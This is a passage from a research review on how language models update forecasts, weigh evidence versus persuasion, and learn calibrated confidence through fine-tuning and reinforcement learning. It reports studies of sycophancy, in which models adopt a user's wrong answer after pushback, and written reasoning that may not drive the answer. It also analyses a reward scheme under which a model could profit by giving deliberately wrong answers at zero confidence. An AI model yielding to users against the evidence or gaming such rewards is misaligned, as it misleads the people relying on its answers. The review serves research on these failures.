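Jhang tested whether the wording of evidence matters by introducing the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of the 15 configurations, the hearsay wording produced a significantly smaller average move, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. This is reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence and should have a likelihood ratio closer to 1. But the hearsay wording also increased the share of moves in the wrong direction in all seven configurations for which Jhang reports that share. For gpt-6.1-sol, it rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. Discounting a source can't explain this increase, because it should shrink a move without reversing it. The hearsay came without any insistence, so the result does not show what a model does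 when a user presses it to change its answer.

The way Jhang asked for the probability mattered more. Jhang sometimes had models give five estimates with weights, then took the weighted average. With this format, OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, moved its forecast by an average of 6.3 points instead of 20.0, and Qwen3-8B by 10.7 instead of 18.6. The average for gpt-6.1-sol fell only from 25.3 to 22.8. The answer format can therefore change how much a small model appears to revise its forecast.

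### A model run afresh has no forecast to revise

Unlike people in a forecasting tournament, who see their old forecast and decide whether to change it, the models in these two studies did not see theirs. They answered two separate requests, and the researchers subtracted one answer from the other. Because a model's answers are sampled randomly, the difference would usually not be zero even if the evidence were the same.

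Jhang measured how much forecasts vary without new evidence by making identical requests twice. The two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. This random variation largely cancels out over hundreds of items, so the average revision is still informative. But for a single question, you can't tell whether a nine-point revision by Qwen3-8B is a response to the evidence or the result of asking again.

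Averaging over more questions doesn't remove the effect of random variation on squared movement, because squares are never negative and so can't cancel. If each answer varies at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, two independent answers have an expected squared difference of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, half the movement that real news caused in the example of the 40% forecast. Nine such revisions would add 0.18, when a forecast that starts at 40% should produce only 0.24 in total by the time the outcome is known.

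Noise also makes revisions look predictable. An answer that happens to be too high will usually be followed by a lower one, as if the forecaster had overreacted and then reversed. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that followed Bayes' rule perfectly. It failed both tests after they added random noise to its reported beliefs. The agent passed once they corrected the tests, partly by estimating the noise from how strongly successive changes reversed each other. The correction assumes that the errors in successive reports are independent.

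Some habits of good human forecasters have no direct counterpart in a model that starts afresh with each forecast. How often it updates depends on how often somebody runs it, and the average change between its forecasts reflects both its response to news and its sampling noise. Before measuring those changes, researchers need to estimate the noise by running the model several times on the same date with the same evidence.

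### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

A model that reasons in writing does have an earlier belief in view, because it can read what it has already written. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether its later beliefs are predictable from its earlier ones. A second model (GPT-4o) read each step of the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. The researchers then fitted a straight line,

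change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant,

where M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.04, for example, the next change after a belief of 80% would be 2 points higher on average than the next change after a belief of 30%.

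Researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in three domains: forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. They ran each model separately with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to favour its first opinion.

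The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations in which a model reasoned alone. Forecasting had the lowest average (0.04) and the Reddit opinions the highest (0.10). The paper gives an average of 0.09 for the conference decisions, but that figure counts three negative scores as positive, and the correct average is 0.06. These are effects per reasoning step, so they could accumulate over a long chain. Instructions to think critically made almost no difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed reliably from zero.

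Measurement noise can't explain the positive scores, because it pushes the score down. On forecasting questions, combinations of model and prompt with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, and at a score of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than always saying 50%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors.

No outside evidence arrived during the reasoning, so the score doesn't measure whether a model refuses to accept contrary evidence, even though the word "entrenchment" suggests that it does. A model would also get a positive score if it started with a cautious forecast and became more definite as it worked out its reasons. That would still be a flaw, because the first forecast should have been more definite, but it doesn't show how the model would treat an article that contradicted it. He and colleagues name this as a subject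 for future work.

### Overreaction to experiments and sluggishness in games

Akke and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search existing datasets for the best protein, molecule or set of reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments, and the next prompt listed the results so far. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the first model's confidence that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination.

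Even after the noise correction, the models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, and high probabilities tended to come down. This overreaction, the opposite of entrenchment, appeared in every round, and the first revision was about three times as large as later ones. To test whether knowledge of chemistry was responsible, the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels in one version and disguised the task as a search among cars, animals and trees in another. The models overreacted in every version.

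The result is good evidence against entrenchment in this setting, but weaker evidence for overreaction. A model that starts with overconfident beliefs will revise them towards the middle even if it handles the data correctly, and the very large first revision is consistent with this. The beliefs also came from text in which the model was planning its next experiments. If it planned to try a different solvent in each round, its beliefs about solvents could appear to swing when only its plans had changed.

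Games allow a stricter test because the strength of each piece of evidence is known. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three openly available models play repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. If one type chooses option A 80% of the time and another chooses it 40% of the time, seeing A doubles the odds that the opponent is the first type. The researchers compared the models' revisions with those Bayes' rule requires. They measured beliefs both by asking the model and by training a probe on its activations.

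In the early rounds, the probe's revisions followed Bayes' rule much better than the stated ones did. For Llama 3.1 70B, they were also about the right size. By the tenth round of the simplest game, however, the probe's revisions had become too small, and their correlation with the correct revisions had fallen to less than half its initial value. In a card game and a word game, the same decline took only three turns. The stated beliefs also deteriorated, but they had started out worse.

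One possible cause is that the model loses track of evidence in the middle of a long history. When the researchers trained probes to read the opponent's past moves from Llama's activations, the first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover and the middle ones the hardest. However, the probe for the opponent's type is an imperfect measure of belief, because the model may not use the information the probe extracts.

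### Carrying a belief from one date to the next

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to give models their earlier forecasts, which they would otherwise forget. Twelve models forecast 230 past events that people had bet on at Polymarket. They forecast each event as of at least three dates, and could search only for articles published by then. In one condition, they started afresh each time. In another, they received a "belief notebook" that they had written on the previous date, with their assessment, the evidence for it, and open questions.

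Even without the notebook, forecasts improved as events unfolded. Across three stages of each event's dates, the average Brier score (0 to 2 version) improved from 0.670 in the earliest stage to 0.606 in the latest. Models that could not search stayed near 0.77 throughout, so the improvement must have come from the news. Between consecutive dates, scores improved by 0.071 when new evidence was most plentiful and by only 0.007 when it was scarcest. A model can therefore produce better forecasts over time without revising anything, just by reading a better set of articles on each date.

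The betting market improved about two and a half times as much as the models did, from 0.597 to 0.438. This suggests that the models made too little use of the news, but the comparison favours the market. Its traders may have had information that was not in the archive, and the researchers chose the forecasting dates partly because the market had moved.

The notebook improved the scores of six models and worsened those of the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best Brier score in both conditions, went from 0.554 to 0.546 with the notebook, apparently because it produced fewer unusable answers. When it gave a usable forecast in both conditions, the scores differed by only 0.001. The notebook more clearly reduced cost, by a median of 24% among the five proprietary models, because they repeated less research. Models that recorded more of the new evidence in their notebooks also improved more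 from the first date to the last (rank correlation 0.74). The number of searches was a weaker predictor of improvement (0.31).

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had a model carry its belief forward over a shorter period, from one search to the next within a single forecast. (This is the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, not the meteorologist who split the Brier score into parts.) After each search, the model rewrites a short record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side, and what it still needs to find out. Without this record, the model's view is scattered through a long transcript of search results, and the model may overlook evidence or count the same fact twice.

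Murphy ran the same system with and without the record on 400 questions and scored it with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The record raised the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.0 points and that of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash by 2.0. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, though this drop is statistically uncertain. Almost all of the improvement was on questions from forecasting platforms and betting markets, where the prompt included the crowd's current forecast. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 78.9 to 84.2. Copying the crowd's forecast would have scored 81.5, so about half of the gain only recovered what the model had lost by departing from it.

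Murphy does not know why the record helped one family of models and not the other. One clue is that the record made the Gemini models more consistent. Across repeated runs on the same market question, the standard deviation of Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts fell from 9.4 points to 3.0. By the earlier formula, two independent runs would typically differ by about 13 points without the record and 4 with it, even if no news arrived between them. The record may have kept the model closer to the crowd's forecast or led to better searches, which Murphy could not test.

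The experiment also doesn't show that the model's revisions became more rational, because Murphy compared only the final forecasts. In one published example, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The forecast went from 50% to 5%, then 65%, then 28%, and the event did not happen. The squared changes, including the last step to zero, add up to 0.78, about three times the 0.25 that a forecast starting at 50% should produce on average. A single path can exceed the average by chance, so it would take many paths to show that the model overreacts.

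Murphy also tried to apply Bayes' rule literally. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen and how typical if it were not. The ratio of the two ratings served as the likelihood ratio. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, better than the starting forecasts' 63.1 but well below the 70.4 that the model reached by revising its record in its own way. The best version also had to weaken each piece of evidence, counting a likelihood ratio of 2 as only about 1.3. This may have been necessary partly because search results repeat one another, like the two articles about the same poll.

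### Why the results point in different directions

The studies gave models different kinds of evidence and different access to their own past.

| Study | New evidence | Could the model see its earlier belief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | A headline | No | Weak match with the crowd; moves reportedly too small |
| Jhang | One clear sentence | No | Moves of 16 to 29 points; right size unknown |
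| He and colleagues | None | Yes, in its own reasoning | Beliefs harden |
| Akke and colleagues | Experimental results | Only its past choices and their results | Beliefs move too much |
| Sobotka and colleagues | An opponent's moves | Only the moves so far | Internal revisions about right at first in one model, later too small |

Models held their beliefs more firmly after reading their own arguments without any new information. They changed their beliefs too much when they received new data and had no record of what they had believed before. A written opinion may keep a model consistent but also make its beliefs harder to change. If so, a belief notebook would reduce noise at the risk of entrenchment, which might help explain why it improved some models and not others. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures.

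Whether a model overreacts or underreacts could also depend on the strength of the evidence. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and in which language models also overreacted to weak signals. Moving a forecast by a similar amount each time would produce this pattern. Suppose a model at 30% always moves up ten points on favourable news. If the likelihood ratio is 1.2, it should have moved to 34%, so 40% is an overreaction. If the ratio is 5, it should have moved to 68%, so ten points is far too little. Models' preference for round numbers would make such a habit more likely.

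Model size also matters. In Jhang's experiment, the two small models that ran locally left their answer unchanged for 16 to 29% of the sentences, compared with 8 to 9% for gpt-6.1-sol, even though the small models' repeated answers varied more. EvolveCast tested only models about as small as these or smaller, so its results may not apply to the best current models.

A model can also respond too little to news while its forecasts move too much overall. The comparison with a crowd measures whether a model's revisions follow the news, and the test for excess movement checks whether they are larger than its uncertainty justifies. A model whose answers vary at random by ten points and barely depend on the articles fails both. Averaging several runs on each date would remove most of the random variation, but the model would still respond too weakly to the news.

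## Can open-mindedness in a model be told apart from being easily persuaded?

A model that agrees with whoever spoke last changes its answer often without weighing the evidence. If researchers only count changed answers, that model looks more open-minded than one that considers a weak argument and rightly keeps its answer. To measure actively open-minded thinking (AOT), researchers need to test whether a model looks for evidence against its view and whether good evidence changes that view more than bad evidence does.

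### Asking models about themselves

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, told three models how open-minded to be, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then gave the models the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality test for people that includes an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. From level 1 to level 3, the score rose from 3 to 40 for Phi-4, from 8 to 57 for GPT-4o-mini and from 30 to 77 for Llama 3.3. Above level 3, only Phi-4's score clearly kept rising.

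Despite its name, this score measures curiosity, imagination and interest in art, which is a different trait from AOT. Someone can love poetry without reconsidering their beliefs. Bilgin and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim the test is valid for models or that it captures what people usually mean by open-mindedness.

Bilgin and colleagues also tested behaviour. They gave a model one side of an ethical dilemma from a set of 46, showed it an argument for the other side, and asked whether it had changed its belief. Each dilemma came from a debate with a known winner. When told to be more open-minded, the models switched more often from the losing side to the winning side, but also from the winning side to the losing one. Bilgin and colleagues conclude that models behave open-mindedly when told to, but the result is equally consistent with the instruction making them easier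 to persuade.

Personality tests have a more general problem with models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared the answers of 56 chat models and 20,993 people on a 300-item test. The test words its items in opposite directions, so an anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

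Suppose answers run from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. An anxious person might average 4 on the first kind of item and 2 on the second. Half the difference between the averages is 1, so the person's anxiety is one point above the midpoint. Half their sum is 3, the midpoint, so the person has no bias towards agreeing. Someone who agrees with everything might average 4 on both kinds, which shows no anxiety and one point of bias.

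By this method, response bias explained 81 to 90% of the differences between models but only 9 to 16% of the differences between people. The ten commercial models tended to be less biased than the open ones but were still more biased than the average person. Choices between gambles had the same problem, since a model that favours option B looks like a risk-taker if B is always the riskier gamble. Sycophancy doesn't easily explain the bias, because some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing.

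Bilgin and colleagues compared each model with itself under different instructions, so bias that differs between models can't explain the rise in their scores. But the rise may show only that models describe themselves as the prompt tells them to. The AOT scale would resist response bias fairly well, because its items are worded in both directions. A model that answered 7 to everything would score 3.6 out of 7, far below the average tournament volunteer's score. Even so, a model, like a person, could endorse open-mindedness on the scale without practising it.

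### Showing models arguments on contested issues

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, measured how models respond to real arguments. They collected 107 debate topics, such as whether to take down historic statues, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about 1,000 human-written arguments. They asked each model, in neutral wording, for its stance, first without arguments and then with arguments that were all on one side, split three to one, or evenly balanced. They tested five models on all the topics and four others on only the ten where the first five disagreed most.

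Triedman and Shmatikov define a model as open-minded on an issue if two different sets of arguments lead it to different stances, regardless of the quality of the arguments. A model that counts the arguments and sides with the majority meets this definition, and so does one that repeats the last argument it read. They acknowledge that their score fundamentally measures how easily someone can manipulate a model's opinions, and they don't say whether a high score is good.

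The score counts only cases where the model's usual stance differs from its stance without arguments. Each case adds the change in the share of answers that favour one side, multiplied by a weight of 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one split and 3 for balanced arguments. The score is this total divided by 9 and multiplied by 100. In the paper's example, a model supports a position in 67% of its answers without arguments and in 14% when most of the arguments oppose it, which adds 0.53 × 2 = 1.06 points to the total.

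This formula weights switching sides most heavily when the arguments are balanced, which is when there is least reason to switch. A model could score 100 only by abandoning its stance every time, even when all the arguments supported it. A model that always gave the same answer when shown no arguments, and switched completely whenever most arguments opposed that answer, would earn 3 of the 9 points and score 33.

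The real scores were much lower, at 5.2 to 7.1 on the full set and 5.7 to 10.6 on the ten most disputed issues, where Grok 3 scored highest. Claude Opus 4 had the highest score on the full set, but this may partly reflect refusals, because taking any stance can count as a change when a model usually refuses. Without arguments in the prompt, it declined to take a position on gun control 83% of the time, and it stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments for either side.

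Some models did more than count arguments. When every argument was against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When one of the four arguments was in favour, the model opposed the law in only 7% of answers. That argument may have persuaded the model because it was the best of the four, or any supporting argument may have been enough to return the model to a view it already held. MillStone can't distinguish these explanations, because it has no ratings of how good each argument is and the issues have no agreed answer.

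### Challenging a model's answer

Questions with known answers make it easier to tell whether a model was wrong to change its answer. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it adopts a user's view at the expense of accuracy, and they usually test for this by having the user object after the model answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4 to 11% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34% when the user made a false claim. Some of the changes after "Are you sure?" may be random variation, since models often answer differently when asked the same thing twice.

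*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) argues that tests in which a single user pushes in one direction can show whether a model yields but not why. The model may yield because it doesn't know the answer, so *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures conformity as a function of the model's uncertainty.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that uncertainty affects how easily models are persuaded. They asked eight current models 200 questions with reasoning switched off, then had a scripted user push an answer three times. On questions with a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. By the end, the models had adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts. On logic puzzles, they adopted it in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue was enough to refute it and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

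The researchers also used each model's first answers in other conversations about the same puzzle to work out which of the harder puzzles it could solve. Models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not. When two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also took the test with maximum reasoning, they solved nearly all of these puzzles and never gave in on any of them.

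A model that is only 30% sure of its best guess has some reason to defer to a user who sounds certain. But the user in this experiment never offered a good reason to switch. Fallacious arguments and emotional appeals worked slightly less well than plain repetition (12.9% and 13.2% against 15.0%). This shows that the models weren't especially susceptible to those tactics, but not that a sound argument would have been more persuasive.

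In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied the strength of the evidence. They gave four models difficult exam questions and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party, or a source that seemed credible, such as an expert or a textbook. In another version, the prompt stated how often the source had been right.

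Models followed the credible sources far more often than they followed the user, and they followed any source more often when its stated record was better. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to side with the source. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, so the models were apparently not just trying to please the user. They treated the user's opinion as evidence and gave it too much weight.

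The researchers then added questions that each model had initially answered wrong, paired with claims for the correct answer, so that half of all the claims were true. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the claims from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far better on a test limited to claims from users, but it can have accepted at most 54% of the true claims from credible sources. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false claims from those sources.

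Sonnet 5's behaviour is easier to defend than that last figure suggests. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of mind by the evidence the model had, not by whether the new answer was right. If a prompt describes a source as reliable, a model can reasonably follow it even if the source turns out to be wrong. Accepting 78% of a user's unsupported claims is harder to justify.

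Reducing sycophancy can also make a model more stubborn. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to the user, the models also followed credible sources less, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models). In two small open models, the researchers set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing them only because they supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they accepted fewer correct answers from credible sources.

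The same model can be both too stubborn and too easily swayed. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemma 3 12B were more likely to keep an earlier choice when they could see it than when it was hidden. Both models also gave opposing advice more weight than they should have under Bayes' rule. Measuring only how often such a model changes its answer could make it look well balanced, because its two errors partly cancel out.

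### Looking for contrary evidence

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose what the model read. AOT also involves seeking out information, which accounted for much of its benefit in the experiments by Haran and colleagues.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models search, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to discover the hidden rule they follow by proposing other triples and learning whether each one fits. Suppose the player guesses "even numbers rising by two", but the real rule is "any rising numbers". Proposing 8, 10, 12 would get another "yes" without exposing the error, while proposing 1, 2, 3, which breaks the guessed rule, would get a "yes" that shows the guess is wrong.

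The measure is the number of proposed triples that contradict the current guess divided by the number that fit it. Among Wason's 29 human players, the ratio was 1.79 for those whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the rest. The eleven model configurations ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly proposed triples that fit their guess. Configurations with higher ratios tended to solve more puzzles.

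Two prompts borrowed from research on people encouraged the models to look for evidence against their guesses. The first instructed the model to propose a triple that was the opposite of the last one in some respect. The second instructed it to track two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but according to their results, this average covers only the six configurations that reasoned before answering. Among the other five, the first prompt raised success from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

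The ratio is an imperfect measure of closed-mindedness. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can also prove it wrong. Performance can also improve without a better search. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14.

The puzzle also gives a model no opinion to defend. *CoBRA* (2025), a toolkit for measuring and adjusting biases in simulated people, comes closer to testing everyday open-mindedness. One of its tasks adapts a classic study in which people preferred to read information that supported their view on a controversial issue.

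### Scoring written reasoning

A forecaster's written explanation may show whether they considered the other side. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such explanations predict accuracy, using 55,463 explanations that volunteers wrote for the Good Judgment Project. GPT-4o scored each one from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, including confirmation bias, use of base rates, and extreme confidence. Another pattern, "Actively Open Minded", is a willingness to seek out and reflect on contrary evidence and to change one's mind because of it.

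The researchers combined the scores using a form of regression that drops patterns adding little. They compared the result with older automated methods, which mostly count words. One of these tools measures how far a text brings together several viewpoints. It uses words like "however" to detect conflicting viewpoints and phrases like "in addition" to detect reinforcing ones.

| Correlation with accuracy | GPT-4o's scores | Older methods |
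|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Forecasters, averaged over a season | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The correlations are lower for single forecasts because luck has a large effect on any one outcome. GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of these old events, but the scores worked nearly as well (0.16 and 0.46) on questions that resolved in 2025, after that data ended. The scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones.

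The pattern for open-mindedness contributed very little. The regression dropped it for single forecasts and gave it a weight of 0.003 for forecasters, compared with 0.046 for whether the explanation matched the stated probability. Signs of poor reasoning were more informative, with weights of −0.036 for oversimplifying and −0.017 for confirmation bias. Open-mindedness may still matter, because the regression may have assigned its effect to related patterns, but the small weight is consistent with the weak link between AOT scores and accuracy in the tournament.

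This method may work less well on models. Karvetski and colleagues warn that people sometimes write justifications after the fact, and a model can easily produce a paragraph beginning with "however" that has no effect on its answer. Human readers may not notice. In the tournament's last season, volunteers' ratings of explanations correlated at 0.62 with the square root of their length but only 0.07 with forecast accuracy. Researchers could check whether a model's reasoning matters by removing the contrary evidence and seeing whether the forecast changes.

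### A test that would separate them

A better test would independently vary the strength of the evidence and which side it supports. The following design is a hypothetical example.

1. Ask the model for the probability of a future event, so that it can't look up the answer or work it out. Ask again in a new conversation to measure random variation.
2. In another conversation, offer it several articles, half labelled as supporting its view and half as opposing it. Let it read two before it answers, and record which it chooses.
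3. In further conversations, show it its first forecast and tell it that a source predicts "yes" or "no". Say that the source has been right on either 80% or 55% of similar questions, then ask for a new probability.

The source's record determines how far the forecast should move. If the source is equally reliable whether the answer is yes or no, being right 80% of the time gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and being right 55% of the time gives about 1.2. Suppose the model starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5. A "yes" from the 80% source raises the odds to 6, or 86%, and a "no" lowers them to 0.375, or 27%.

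The table shows the expected pattern for three imaginary models that all start at 60%. The open-minded model follows Bayes' rule, the stubborn model updates only on evidence that supports its current view, and the sycophantic model moves towards whatever it was last told.

| | Open-minded | Stubborn | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong source says yes | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| Weak source says yes | 65% | 65% | 80% |
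| Weak source says no | 55% | 60% | 35% |
| Strong source says no | 27% | 60% | 35% |
| Reads opposing articles | Often | Rarely | Only if the user seems to want it |

MillStone's definition would count both the open-minded and the sycophantic model as open-minded, since each ends up on different sides of 50% depending on which answer the strong source supports. The weak source distinguishes them because it moves the open-minded model by only 5 points but the sycophantic one by 20 or 25, as far as the strong source does. The stubborn model can be identified by its response to a source that supports "no". Researchers would need to average over many questions to cancel out random variation.

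Two changes would make the test more realistic. The user could make the same prediction as the source, with the same stated record, to show whether the model gives users special treatment. Researchers could also replace the track records with good and bad arguments, since judging an argument is harder than reading a percentage. They would then need people to rate the arguments in advance, and they would no longer know exactly how much the model should revise its answer.

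Existing studies cover most parts of such a test separately. Shapira and colleagues varied a source's track record, but the source's claims always contradicted the model's answer, so they could not see whether the model too easily accepts evidence that agrees with it. MillStone and the belief-box experiment varied the direction of the arguments but not their strength. Jhang measured changes in probability in both directions, but with evidence of unknown strength. *Failing to Falsify* and *CoBRA* cover the search for contrary evidence. Running all the parts on the same models would also show whether the models that look for opposing evidence are the ones that weigh it well.

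## Can a model be trained to state calibrated confidence?

Several training methods make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy much more closely, at least on questions like those it trained on. They less consistently teach it to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. All Brier scores in this section use the 0 to 1 version.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own success rates

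Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave the first demonstration in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They took GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) to write a confidence level after its answers to arithmetic questions. They divided 21 kinds of task into sub-tasks, for instance by the number of digits, and built the training examples in three steps.

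1. GPT-3 answers 100 questions from each sub-task.
2. The researchers calculate the share it got right.
3. They attach that share, as a percentage, to every answer in the sub-task, whether the answer was right or wrong.

GPT-3 was fine-tuned to state its confidence, mainly on addition and subtraction questions. It was then tested on multiplication and division, and separately on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks but 65% on the questions with several answers, so a model that had only learned to state low confidence would have done badly on them. On those questions, the fine-tuned model had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), while always stating the one confidence level that worked best in training scored 0.34. On multiplication and division, the model did no better than that constant (0.155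 against 0.153).

These labels can teach a model which kinds of question it often gets wrong, but not which of its individual answers are wrong. If GPT-3 usually fails at multiplying two-digit numbers, even "10 × 10 = 100" gets a low label. To test whether GPT-3 had learned only surface clues, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format. This model was almost as good as GPT-3 on questions with several answers (0.297 against 0.290) but clearly worse on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127).

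They used fine-tuning partly because OpenAI's tools made it easy, and considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule to be more principled.

### Why rewarding only correct answers does not teach doubt

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p whether the model writes "60% sure" or "100% sure". Declining to answer also earns 0, so guessing never earns less than declining.

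Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA in this way. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When the researchers then asked for its confidence, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores it would get by writing "100%" after every answer. Its ECE had fallen from 0.53 before training, but only because the model got more answers right. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

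### Subtracting a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues propose an alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyzes what might be wrong, and states its confidence q. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
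| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the expected reward for an answer is highest, at p², when the model reports the answer's actual chance of being right. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model reports 60%, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09 if it reports 30%. Claiming 100% for the first answer would reduce its expected reward to 0.20.

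The Brier penalty alone would not work, because the model could avoid it by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. That would earn 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stated at 60% confidence, would earn −0.24 on average. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive.

It does not remove it if the penalty is logarithmic. With honest confidence, the expected reward would then be

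p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward for giving it is −0.19. The expected reward is negative whenever that chance is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0, so in all those cases the model earns more by giving one.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. At any honest confidence p, the penalty when the answer is right must not exceed the penalty when it is wrong by more than the reward for being right. For the Brier penalty, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds the reward of 1. For the logarithmic penalty, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite reward satisfies the condition for every p. The flaw may matter less in practice, because raising the reward from 1 to 5 would confine it to answers with less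 than about a 2% chance of being right.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 maths problems. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would often lack information. The table compares RLCR with correctness-only reward and with a classifier (a second copy of the model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right). "Other" means the average over datasets outside the training domain.

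| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Maths, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
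| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, but an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 on other datasets is still poor. The classifier was better at spotting errors in maths, but this ability transferred less well to other subjects.

The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

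### Scoring every number the model might have written

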